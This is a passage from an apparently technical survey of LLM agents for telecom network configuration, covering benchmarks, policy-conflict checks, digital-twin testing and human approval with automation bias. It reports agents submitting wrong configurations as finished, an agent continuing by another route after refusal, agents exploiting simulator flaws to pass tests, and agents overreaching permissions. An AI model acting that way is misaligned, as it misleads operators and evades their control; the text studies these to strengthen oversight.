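| Protogeros and colleagues | Repair faulty networks in one pass | 231 networks | 25.5% fully repaired |
| Liu and colleagues | Configure emulated networks step by step | 480 tasks | 85.2% fully correct |

Lin and colleagues obtained their requests from network operators and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without the verifier, only 33.33% of the outputs had proper YANG syntax. The verifier corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds. The underlying counts are unclear, because 33.33% of 39 outputs is 13, which leaves 26 faulty ones, and 87.5% of 26 is not a whole number.

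The remaining errors were mostly ones that a schema check cannot detect, such as inconsistent addresses and network numbers, omitted devices, and missing deny rules. When the model had no information about the current network, none of its outputs were correct even with the verifier, since a schema check can make an output valid but cannot supply facts the model lacks.

Sarıdaş and colleagues loaded every configuration into a base-station simulator and counted it as a success only if the station started without errors and matched the request. The 94.4% success rate comes from the version that both generated and verified configurations in segments, with an LLM as verifier. Of its remaining errors, 99.45% were invalid values and almost none were syntax errors. A program that knows the permitted values and how they depend on each other could look for such errors without a second LLM. The test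 used only ten prompts, all for one type of base station, so the success rate may not carry over to other equipment.

Lira and colleagues' small model runs on the operator's own computers, which keeps configuration data private. More of its outputs met the goal than had fully correct syntax, so at least 17% of outputs met the goal but contained syntax errors that might make a router reject them. Fricke and Jasperneite tested their 5G assistant on 50 prompts but report no success rate.

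In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It passed an average of 96.1% of the checks per task but completed only 85.2% of the tasks, and a single failed check can make a site unreachable. In 3.3% of tasks, it submitted a wrong configuration as finished, which looks like a success to an operator. Most of its other failures came from running out of its 20 permitted steps, which an operator notices. With a much smaller model, the share of wrong submissions reached 46%.

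Protogeros and colleagues tested models on a harder task. Their networks had 20 to 754 routers and about 16,000 configuration lines on average, and most contained several faults. The models had one attempt and no feedback from a verifier. GPT-5.2 restored the most requirements but also broke more working ones than Claude 4.5 Opus, so the repair score alone is not enough to choose a model. The regression rate, which is the number of newly broken requirements divided by all those broken before or after the repair, was 8.6% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

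*TeleCom-Bench* (2026), a set of 22,678 test items based on industrial telecom work, also found that models were consistently better at diagnosing problems than at producing actions that could be executed. None of these tests reports results for the strongest models of December 2026, so today's error rates are probably lower.

### Comparing new requests with standing policies

A program can easily apply a policy such as "two active carriers along the railway" once someone has written it as a rule. But engineers make requests in ordinary language, and a conflict may depend on which machines belong to a group or which links two flows share. Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026), in *NetInspector*, tested whether language models can find such conflicts. Their benchmark contains 2,224 synthetic cases in campus, enterprise and wide-area networks, of which 437 contain a violation. There are six types:

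- Negation: one policy allows traffic that another blocks.
- Hierarchy: a request for one machine contradicts a rule for its group.
- Synonym: different names for the same service, such as "ssh" and "secure shell", hide a conflict.
- Path: two policies require incompatible chains of firewalls or similar devices.
- Time: contradictory rules apply at overlapping times.
- Bandwidth: the commitments exceed what the link can carry.

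The paper's counts for the six types add up to only 400, and the missing 37 are all in the campus network.

The paper's abstract reports that language models missed 35 to 48% of violations (the false negative rate), but the evaluation section gives the same range for older methods that use no language model. In the table of intent-resolution results, which compares the methods directly, models that could not query the network missed 32 to 58% of violations. The model that missed 32% also raised false alarms on 47% of harmless requests. A specially trained GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on only 5% but missed 57% of violations.

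A random forest, an older statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, outperformed them all. It missed 6% of violations and raised false alarms on 16% of harmless requests. But it depended on numerical features that people had defined by hand. When the services and wording changed, the F1 score of the older system built on this method fell from about 0.85 to 0.55. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

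NetInspector gives the language model six tools for querying a live record of the network, including tools to list the members of a group, find the path between two machines and look up a bandwidth limit. The model must retrieve at least one fact before it can give a verdict. The table below shows results from the paper's comparison of designs. Each pair of numbers gives the missed violations out of 437, then the false alarms among 1,787 harmless requests.

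| Model | Simple prompt | Network state in the prompt | Model queries the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 / 11 | 87 / 72 | 66 / 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 / 5 | 49 / 68 | 53 / 24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 72 / 573 | 105 / 154 | 116 / 83 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 172 / 57 | 23 / 144 | 19 / 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 / 83 | 76 / 135 | 84 / 80 |

With queries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 missed 4% of violations instead of 39%. The paper's text reports a miss rate of about 3% for NetInspector and an improvement of more than 30 percentage points, but in this table only Claude-Haiku-4.5 comes close to that miss rate or improves by that much. For four of the five models, most or all of the reduction in misses came from putting the network state in the prompt, and queries then mainly reduced false alarms. An operator that cannot build a query system could still gain a lot by putting the relevant facts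 in the prompt.

Only Claude-Haiku-4.5 missed a smaller share of violations than the random forest, which missed 6%. The two tables are not strictly comparable, because about half the cases in the first were violations, judging by its F1 scores, compared with a fifth in the second.

All five models are small and much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, but on configuration rather than policy conflicts. A stronger model would probably reason better about the facts it has, but it would still need the software to supply the list of machines in each group.

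To save time, NetInspector first discards every policy that shares no named entity with the new request. This cuts the number of model calls by about 90%, and checking a request against 100 policies takes 22 to 107 seconds, depending on the model. The filter could discard real conflicts, although Zhang, Hu and Gu consider it safe. A request for one machine and a rule for its group may have no name in common, even though they are a typical hierarchy conflict. To catch such conflicts, the software would have to replace each group with its members before filtering.

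### A capacity conflict

Bandwidth conflicts need only arithmetic. Suppose a link carries 50 Mbit/s, one policy guarantees 40 Mbit/s to a hospital, and a new request would guarantee 30 Mbit/s to an office. The two guarantees add up to 70 Mbit/s, so the operator cannot honour both when both customers use their full share. With gᵢ for each guarantee on a link and C for its capacity, the rule is

Σ gᵢ ≤ C.

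NetInspector uses a different rule, instructing the model to declare a conflict if a guaranteed minimum plus a maximum equals or exceeds the link's capacity. One example in the instructions labels a minimum of 40 Mbit/s and a maximum of 60 Mbit/s on a 100 Mbit/s link as a conflict. This is wrong, because a maximum limits what a group may use but reserves no capacity. The link can guarantee the group 40 Mbit/s and limit it to 60 Mbit/s.

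The rule can also miss real conflicts. A minimum of 40 and a maximum of 30 for the same group contradict each other on any link, but the rule does not flag them on a link of 100 because their sum is only 70. The model might still detect the contradiction when it compares the wording. A sound check must test both that the minimums on a link do not add up to more than its capacity and that no group's minimum exceeds its maximum.

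The paper also presents a minimum bandwidth of 40 and a maximum of 60 on a link with a capacity of 50 as a violation that language models overlook. By the sound rule, the models were right not to flag it, because the link can carry the guaranteed 40 and the cap of 60 never takes effect. If the researchers labelled the benchmark's 90 bandwidth violations by their own rule, they scored some wrong answers as correct.

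Comparing policies in pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more policies, as the researchers acknowledge. Three guarantees of 20 Mbit/s on a 50 Mbit/s link pass every pairwise check, since any two add up to 40, but together they need 60. To catch this, the software has to keep a running total of the bandwidth guaranteed on each link.

The satellite operator also needs to add up the guarantees in each region. Suppose moving 20% of the beam capacity would cut the quieter region from 670 to 470 Mbit/s, and guarantees to aviation and emergency users there total 500 Mbit/s. The plan fails even though no single guarantee exceeds the remaining capacity.

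### A second language model as the checker

A language model can check things that other programs cannot, such as whether a plan covers everything an engineer asked for in a long message. An LLM verifier raised the success rate from 39% to 89% on the prompt that Sarıdaş and colleagues' single-pass generator handled worst.

The main weakness is that the writer and the checker can make the same mistakes. Sarıdaş and colleagues used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, for both jobs. As an invented example, suppose 10% of drafts are faulty and the checker misses 20% of faults. If it is equally likely to miss a fault whatever the cause, 2% of drafts are faulty and still pass. But suppose half the faults come from something that also misleads the checker, such as an ambiguous manual, and it misses all of those. If it still misses 20% of the rest, 5% + 1% = 6% of drafts are faulty and pass, three times as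 many.

Checking the configuration with a model from another company may help, but if that model reads the same week-old traffic report as the model that proposed the configuration, both will miss a festival that the report doesn't cover. The checker should therefore fetch its own evidence. An attacker who controls a document that both models read may also be able to deceive both.

*Can You Check That?* (2026) proposes accepting a model's output only if it passes deterministic network checks, however confident the model is and however many models agree. These checks always give the same result for the same draft, and tools such as Batfish can also show an example of a packet that the draft would mishandle. But they test only the requirements that someone has specified. If nobody had recorded that contractors must not reach the management ports, the faulty filter would pass.

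Writing the specification is therefore a large part of the work. Protogeros and colleagues had an unusually complete specification because they extracted it from correct networks, with an average of about 12,700 requirements per network. An operator can extract requirements from its live network in the same way, but existing faults then become requirements, and every intended change appears as a violation until someone updates the list.

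A language model can draft the specification, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the draft must be checked against the original requirement. The reference answer may also be flawed. In Fricke and Jasperneite's example, the command given as correct logs in with "admin" as both name and password and turns off verification of the server's certificate. A verifier that compared a model's output with that command would approve both flaws.

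The operator can let a second model block a plan or send it to an engineer with a question, for example about the hospital's backup site, which no written policy mentions. The second model's approval should never override a deterministic check that failed or did not run.

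## Testing the effect in a simulation of the network

A carrier plan can pass every check on its commands and still overload a cell. The solver behind the plan requires each cell's traffic to fit on the carriers that stay on, but it treats the coverage carrier's capacity as a fixed number. In practice, capacity depends on where the phones are. The highest data rate a carrier can deliver to a phone is

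R = W × log₂(1 + S),

where W is the carrier's bandwidth and S is the strength of the wanted signal divided by that of interference and noise together. Suppose a phone needs 5 Mbit/s from a 20 MHz carrier. Close to the antenna, where S might be 15, the carrier could deliver 80 Mbit/s, so the phone uses about 6% of it. At the edge of the cell, where S might be 1, the carrier could deliver only 20 Mbit/s, and the same phone uses 25%.

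Nobody knows S exactly in advance. Walls and trees weaken the signal. Phones that lose their capacity carrier move to other carriers or neighbouring cells. These then transmit more and interfere with one another, so S falls and every phone there needs a larger share. A crowd leaving a concert can shift the load from one cell to the next in minutes. An operator can estimate the combined effect by trying the plan in a digital twin, a simulation of the live network kept up to date with the network's data.

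Opinions differ on how much to rely on test results from a twin. Zhang and colleagues treat simulation as an optional addition to rule-based checks. NGMN wants agents' changes validated in a twin before they reach the live network, and *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes an LLM agent that must consult a twin before it deploys any radio control application. *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (2025) goes further and proposes automatically applying changes that pass in the twin to the live network. Because current twins make errors, automatic deployment is hard to defend for anything but small changes.

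### Building the twin

A digital twin of a radio network needs the antennas' positions and settings, a model of how signals travel, and a pattern of users and traffic. The operator's inventory and management systems supply the settings, and telemetry supplies the traffic loads. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) used an Ericsson simulator with seven sites and 2,000 users. They took the traffic pattern from a live network and scaled it until the simulated carriers were about as busy as the real ones.

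More detailed simulations take more computing time. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) simulates individual data packets, and needs about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. If the paper's formula for run time holds beyond the sizes tested, 40 cells with 600 phones would take around five hours per simulated second. An operator that wants to simulate a whole night needs a coarser simulation, such as Bouton and colleagues' simulator, which uses hourly snapshots. But snapshots can miss short drops in service quality. In an emulated test in *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026), the service-quality score fell to about 75% as traffic rose, and recovered to about 96% once the software had switched cells back on. *Satellite Intelligence* suggests a compromise for satellites, which is to screen many options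 in a simulation that takes little computing and then try the strongest on a real network stack.

The model of how signals travel also introduces errors. Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, fed simulated and measured radio channels for 20 indoor positions into the same 5G equipment. They traced the differences to wrongly modelled building materials and to effects close to the antenna. The antenna effects varied with position, so a single correction for the whole room would not remove them.

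The operator then has to compare the twin with the live network. OpenTwin infers the network's settings from its KPIs, simulates them, and keeps the version that best reproduces the measurements. It then corrects the output as new measurements arrive. In simulation-based tests, this correction cut the median KPI error from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%, depending on network size.

A twin can match the network closely and still be wrong. As OpenTwin's match improved, only about four of its eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away. For example, a twin with too much traffic and too strong a signal could still show the correct load while both carriers are on, because the two errors cancel. They may no longer cancel once the phones move to the coverage carrier.

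### Running the test

3GPP has specified simulation as a management service, according to *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026). An authorised program requests a scenario, and the digital twin's software loads current data, runs the scenario and returns a report. One intended use is checking energy-saving policies. A reasonable procedure for testing a single proposal has six steps.

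1. Freeze the current state. The software saves the configuration, loads, known faults and planned work, each with its timestamp, and starts every run from this copy.
2. Run the change and the option of doing nothing, with the same simulated users in both. Any difference then comes from the change.
3. Vary the traffic, from an ordinary night to a sudden crowd.
4. Add failures, at least of each neighbouring site in turn.
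5. Compare the KPIs with their limits throughout the run, including the minutes in which carriers switch off and on.
6. Report a range for each KPI, and name every scenario that failed.

*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) lists flash crowds, linked cell outages and interference spikes as stress scenarios. The tutorial adds natural disasters and floods of signalling messages, like the one that prolonged the AT&T outage after engineers had undone the original mistake. An LLM can help extend the list. In *Adversarial Network Imagination* (2026), an LLM proposes failures and a twin simulates the damage and possible repairs. This is a safe use of an LLM because a poor suggestion wastes only a simulation run.

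The table shows invented results for the carrier plan. Load is demand as a share of capacity on the busiest coverage carrier, and the operator's limit is 80%.

| Scenario | Nothing changes | Plan, central forecast | Plan with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 34% | 55% | 63% | Passes |
| Late concert | 46% | 72% | 82% | Fails |
| Major accident while the hospital's backup site is off the air | 62% | 108% | 125% | Fails |

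On the concert night, the central forecast of 72% is below the limit, but the twin's margin of error on such nights is 10 percentage points. The load could reach 82%, so the plan fails. The agent can resubmit the plan without the cell near the concert hall. This reduces the saving by about 2 kWh, based on the 133 Wh per quarter of an hour that *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) uses for a 5G cell.

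The last row shows the danger at the hospital even if the maintenance calendar is missing, because the procedure switches off each neighbouring site regardless of planned work. The danger appears only when the outage coincides with a surge in traffic, since one coverage carrier could serve the hospital if the backup site failed on a quiet night. With four neighbouring sites for each of the 12 cells and three traffic patterns, there are 144 scenarios, each of which needs two runs. An operator that can't run them all should start with the critical sites.

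OpenTwin approves an action only if every outcome in its predicted range is acceptable, so it rejects many safe actions. At the loosest setting in one set of tests, it approved 47% of the safe actions and achieved about 40% of the energy saving possible with perfect foresight. About 8% of the actions it approved still proved unsafe.

A range also gives good protection only if the model that produces it is accurate. In Bouton and colleagues' simulations, controllers that allowed for uncertainty switched carriers off less often and broke the limit on data rates less often. In a replay of data from a live network, these controllers again proposed switching carriers off for fewer hours, but their estimated overloads were slightly more frequent. The researchers suggest poor accuracy as one possible reason.

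### Testing the satellite proposal

A satellite's path is easier to predict than demand, weather or equipment failures. The simulator in *SKYLINK* (2025), a paper on managing the links of low-orbit networks, calculates the position of every satellite and ground station in advance, but must estimate demand from the population below. A population map does not show demand from a diverted flight or a ship in distress. Rain also weakens the signal, and a gateway (a ground station that connects satellites to the internet) can fail or lose capacity.

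In the invented example, the satellite has 1,000 Mbit/s to share, and the agent proposes moving 20% of that out of the quieter region. This time, guarantees to emergency and aviation users there total 400 Mbit/s, so the plan passes the capacity check. The table gives the central forecast of the capacity left in the quieter region, in Mbit/s.

| Scenario | No shift | 10% shift | 20% shift |
|---|---|---|---|
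| Clear sky, all gateways working | 670 | 570 | 470 |
| Rain cuts the region's capacity by 20% | 536 | 456 | 376 |
| Gateway failure cuts total capacity to 740 | 496 | 422 | 348 |
| Severe storm halves the region's capacity | 335 | 285 | 235 |

The 20% shift fails in ordinary rain. With a margin of 30 Mbit/s, the 10% shift also fails if a gateway is lost, because the simulated 422 Mbit/s could be as low as 392, below the 400 needed to meet the guarantees. A shift of 8% would leave about 437 Mbit/s, or 407 after the margin, and would still raise speeds in the busier region from 6 to about 7.5 Mbit/s per terminal. In the severe storm, the guarantees fail even without a shift. That result alone is no reason to reject the plan, but any shift would make the shortage worse, so the operator should cancel the plan if there is a storm warning. The operator should also vary the 400 Mbit/s requirement,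 since diverted flights would increase it.

The operator cannot correct the split once contact has ended, so the timing of the tests matters. *Digital-Twin-Aided Dynamic Spectrum Sharing and Resource Management in Integrated Satellite-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) first plans with forecasts from a twin and then refines the plan with real-time information. The satellite operator could likewise run the full set of scenarios an hour ahead, then repeat the critical ones with the latest weather and gateway status shortly before the last command. If a result changed from pass to fail, the satellite would keep its present split.

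### Experiments with language models

A brief search found only one paper that gives figures for how an LLM's proposals performed in a simulated radio or satellite network. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) simulated a low-orbit satellite on which a learned controller divided bandwidth among 19 beams. Whenever the traffic pattern changed, another program could propose new weights for the controller's goals, such as high data rates and few outages. Li compared fixed weights with those from hand-written rules, a small neural network and a fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters.

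| Source of the weights | Familiar traffic, Mbit/s | Unfamiliar traffic, Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 331 | Not given |
| Rules | 343 | 306 |
| Small neural network | 358 | 325 |
| Language model | 192 | 45 |

The language model's proposals had the correct structure, so a schema check would have passed them. Li blames the inconsistency of the proposed values. The weight on outages jumped between about 0.005 and 0.5, and each jump disrupted the controller's learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the neural network learned from 22,000 examples and the language model from 1,980. Each method had only three runs. A much larger language model might also be steadier. The controller was still learning when the weights changed, so the result applies less directly to an agent that proposes one change to a finished system.

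In a second experiment, Li used the language model to translate an operator's commands into goals and left the weights to the neural network. The arrangement with the language model scored 0.52 for meeting the stated goals, compared with 0.57 for one with a keyword parser and 0.53 for one that ignored the commands. Their average data rates were 145, 212 and 194 Mbit/s respectively, with very large variation between runs. Li still sees value in the language model because it alone distinguished the meanings of different commands, but that ability did not measurably improve the results in this experiment.

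LLM agents can also run the tests. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) had agents assess a proposed change to a fixed internet network, write a test plan and carry it out in a digital twin, leaving final approval to a person. On synthetic changes and past incidents at a large provider, the system detected every error within six to seven minutes. The researchers, from Cisco and the operator Swisscom, reported diagnostic coverage of 92–96%. Past incidents fairly test whether the agents find known kinds of error, but this twin does not simulate radio signals or moving users.

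Most simulations of the carrier decision use controllers without an LLM. In *ONDT* (2026), switching off capacity cells saved about 35% of the energy, and the share of time when users' data rates were too low rose by three to four percentage points. *RAN-JEPA* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used real base-station equipment with four cells and up to 500 emulated phones. Its controller compared "sleep" with "keep on" from the same starting point. With about 5.5 percentage points of extra congestion time, it kept cells asleep 17.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a controller based on a simple rule.

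None of these experiments confirmed its results on a live network. Wu and colleagues worked in a laboratory, and Bouton and colleagues replayed a week of live data without applying any of the proposed actions.

### How a twin misleads

Stale data are the most common cause. A snapshot taken at 15:10 does not include a fault that begins at 20:00, so the carrier plan should go through the twin again shortly before 01:00. Fresh reports can also be wrong. On the OpenTwin testbed, base-station software acknowledged a command as successful although the setting never changed. A twin that relied on such acknowledgements would simulate the network with the wrong settings. *Agentic AI-RAN* proposes disconnecting a twin that has drifted too far from the real network and continuing with conservative safeguards. For the energy plan, that would mean leaving the carriers on.

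Missing dependencies are harder to notice. Bouton and colleagues' controllers decided about each sector without data on its neighbours, and the researchers think that switch-offs in neighbouring sectors caused some of the violations. The same could happen with the 12 cells. If the operator tests them one at a time in the twin, each result may depend on spare capacity in a cell that the plan also reduces. The operator therefore has to simulate the whole plan at once, together with the changes other agents have planned for that night.

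An agent that revises its plan after every failed simulation may also learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. If the twin covers the 40 cells but not the suburbs around them, and stops counting phones that leave the area, plans that push traffic outwards will pass. The agent will find these plans by trial and error, without any intention to deceive. The operator should keep some scenarios hidden from the agent and use them for one final test, preferably in a second simulator. The connection between model and simulator needs testing too. In Li's early experiments, a sign error turned penalties into rewards and went undetected through four rounds.

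### Measuring the twin's error

The best evidence of a twin's accuracy comes from changes the operator has already made. For each past switch-off, the software loads the state saved beforehand, forecasts the peak load and compares it with the measured peak. Conformal prediction then uses the forecast errors to set a margin. If the real peak exceeded the forecast by at most 10 percentage points on 36 of 39 busy nights, the operator can use 10 points as a 90% margin, as in the concert example.

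The twin also needs testing on nights when the network changes. On live data, two of Bouton and colleagues' models had similar average errors. When the input showed that a capacity carrier was off, one model correctly predicted that the carrier's load would fall to zero, but the other predicted almost the usual load. The average error hid this most important fault because most of the data came from hours in which nothing switched.

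The operator should also compare the twin's predictions with a trivial forecast, such as assuming that the load will stay the same. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for their model's predictions of the load on neighbouring cells after a switch-off. The model's error was 97–100% of the trivial forecast's error, and the two other methods they tested did worse than the trivial forecast.

Past changes test the twin only on changes that engineers considered safe. Unplanned outages add to this evidence because they show where phones reconnect when a site fails. In a laboratory, engineers can also carry out changes that the twin rejected. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues tested two such changes, each of which weakened a radio signal. The larger reduction took the data rate below the 30 Mbit/s minimum, as predicted, but the smaller one left it just above, so rejecting that change had been slightly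 too strict.

Sometimes a small live trial is a better test than simulation. If engineers expect a new antenna angle to lower the load by two percentage points and the digital twin's margin of error is ten points, more simulation will not show whether they are right, but a week's trial on two ordinary cells might. A trial is also better for a kind of change that has no past examples for comparison, provided that few customers are at risk and service would return within minutes. A trial cannot replace simulation of rare events, such as a major accident at the hospital.

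## Getting a meaningful human approval

After a plan passes its checks and simulations, an engineer decides whether it goes ahead. This step protects customers only if the engineer would notice and stop a bad plan. Cui and colleagues ask how human review can be "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation". They outline a procedure but leave that question open. Their document is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires on 2 January 2027. Under the rules for such drafts, it should be cited only as work in progress.

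### The review step by step

In this design, the software should give each draft configuration a risk level. This level is based on the scope of the change, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policies involved, the confidence score and how often earlier changes had to be rolled back. The engineer then takes four steps, shown here with the plan to switch off 12 capacity carriers.

1. Verify the result. The engineer compares the plan with the original request and the operator's policies. The request was to save energy without harming service, so the engineer checks both halves of it.
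2. Check compliance. The plan must meet regulations and operational policies, such as the duty to carry emergency calls.
3. Check security. The engineer looks for misconfigurations and unintended changes to access. An energy plan has no reason to touch user accounts or logging.
4. Correct. The engineer documents any problem and changes the plan, for example by removing the hospital's cell.

The engineer finally approves, modifies, rejects or defers the plan, and the system records the decision.

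If an engineer modifies the plan, it should go back through the automated checks and the simulation, because an engineer can mistype a cell number just as a model can make one up.

A rejection has to bind the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, one interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still within the intended limits. If an engineer refuses to let the energy agent switch off the hospital's carrier, the agent should not propose halving that carrier's power ten minutes later. The engineer should therefore record what the refusal covers, such as "no reduction of capacity at this site tonight".

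An engineer who defers a decision asks for more evidence and leaves the network unchanged in the meantime. Cui and colleagues name this option in their text, but the data model in their appendix offers only approve, modify and reject. An interface that followed the data model would have no option to defer, so a busy engineer who was unsure might approve. The data model also has no fields for a reason, an expiry time or a second reviewer.

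### What the draft leaves to the operator

An outage at the Australian operator Optus on 18 September 2025 shows what can go wrong when a review procedure has gaps, although it did not involve language models. Optus's contractor Nokia was preparing to upgrade a firewall. As a precaution, an Optus engineer chose to isolate the firewall first, which is safe only if someone diverts the traffic. Nokia chose an old procedure that left out the diversion, and three peer reviews missed the error, according to the trade-press coverage of an independent review in TelSoc's *News and Events*. Ordinary calls took another path, but only 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected. RNZ (2025) reports that the outage resulted in two deaths. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties.

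An operator that adopts the draft's procedure still has to decide who may review changes. A reviewer should have worked on the part of the network being changed, have access to sources the agent lacked, and be free to refuse the change without the requester's permission. At Optus, none of the six previous upgrades of that type of firewall had involved isolation, so a reviewer who knew the history would have had a reason to ask why this one did. The independent review also found that morale in the contractor's offshore operation seemed poor, which may have discouraged staff from challenging errors.

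When an action's class requires a second approval, the two reviewers must work independently. If three reviewers each caught 60% of faults independently, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of faults would get past all of them. But reviewers who see a colleague's approval may read less carefully, and reviewers who all lack the same fact will miss the same fault. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

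An approval should cover one exact version of a plan and lapse when the facts behind it change. For example, an engineer's 17:00 approval of the carrier plan could lapse if anyone edits the plan, a neighbouring site raises an alarm, or a new forecast falls outside the range the engineer saw. It should also lapse if the change has not begun by, say, 01:30. For the satellite, the approval ends when the pass ends.

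If nobody answers in time, the agent should pause rather than proceed, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. Before the Optus outage, Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead that night, received no reply and went ahead. With the carrier plan, waiting uses an extra 24 kWh.

In an emergency, waiting for approval can harm customers. The operator can approve some responses in advance and let a single on-call engineer authorise others, provided that they restore service, expire after about an hour, and go to a second engineer for review the next day. Planned work must not be able to use this route. Nokia rated an upgrade planned weeks ahead as both urgent and "no impact", so the upgrade bypassed a deeper engineering review. Requiring a live alarm or outage ticket for every emergency approval would prevent this.

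### Automation bias

Even a qualified reviewer with enough time may defer too readily to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An engineer who overlooks the maintenance at the hospital's backup site makes an error of omission. Such errors are hard to avoid because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

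The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an experiment in which very experienced radiologists read mammograms correctly 82.3% of the time when an AI system's suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong, so experience did not protect them from being misled. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and also reports large trials in which AI support helped doctors find more cancers.

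Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Telling network engineers about automation bias is worthwhile, but an operator should not count it as a safeguard.

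*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives a full account of a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. According to the safety report, they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a plan on a review screen should therefore take no more clicks than approving it. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, cites some research in which hurried people relied more on automation and some in which they relied on it less.

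There is also evidence that professionals do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent in studies that gave experts their own kind of work. Network engineers who review changes to their own network most resemble these experts, so the crowd-worker studies probably overstate how biased the engineers would be.

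### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. Coding agents provide the best recent data on this approval fatigue because they ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal.

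Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

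Anthropic was promoting the classifier, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But neither of these easily explains the decline during a session, because both applied throughout.

Reviewers outside software do better, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40%.

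Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 133 (67%) of the 199 out-of-task requests that reached them. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because the second saw only requests that its own rules had referred back, and Yan recruited some of its members later without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will answer more carefully just because they get fewer requests.

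The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, although a plan may also contain more to dislike.

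None of these studies tested network staff. An engineer reviewing one overnight plan is more like the coding user who reads a plan than the one who clicks through commands. The engineer is also accountable for the result. Both are reasons to expect a detection rate well above 13.6%. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the plan that includes the hospital looks like any other. The Optus reviewers were professionals examining a written procedure, and all of them missed the fault. An operator can't take a detection rate from any of this research and has to measure its own.

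### Two reviewers and 300 proposals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator's agents produce 300 proposals a day, of which three are faulty. Two reviewers working eight hours each have 960 minutes, or 3.2 minutes per proposal if they review everything. If they catch 60% of faults at that speed, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 faulty proposals a day get through on average.

Alternatively, the software ranks the proposals by risk and the reviewers examine only the riskiest 30, for 32 minutes each. With more time per proposal, they catch 90% of the faults in those 30. If the 30 proposals contain 80% of all the faults, that is 2.4 faults, of which the reviewers miss 0.24. The other 0.6 are among the 270 proposals that nobody reviews, so 0.84 faults get through in total, 30% fewer than before.

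The advantage depends entirely on the ranking. With s for the share of faults among the riskiest 30, the number that get through is

3 × (1 − 0.9 × s).

| Share of faults in the riskiest 30 | Faults that get through each day |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 67% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.65 |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 2.73 |

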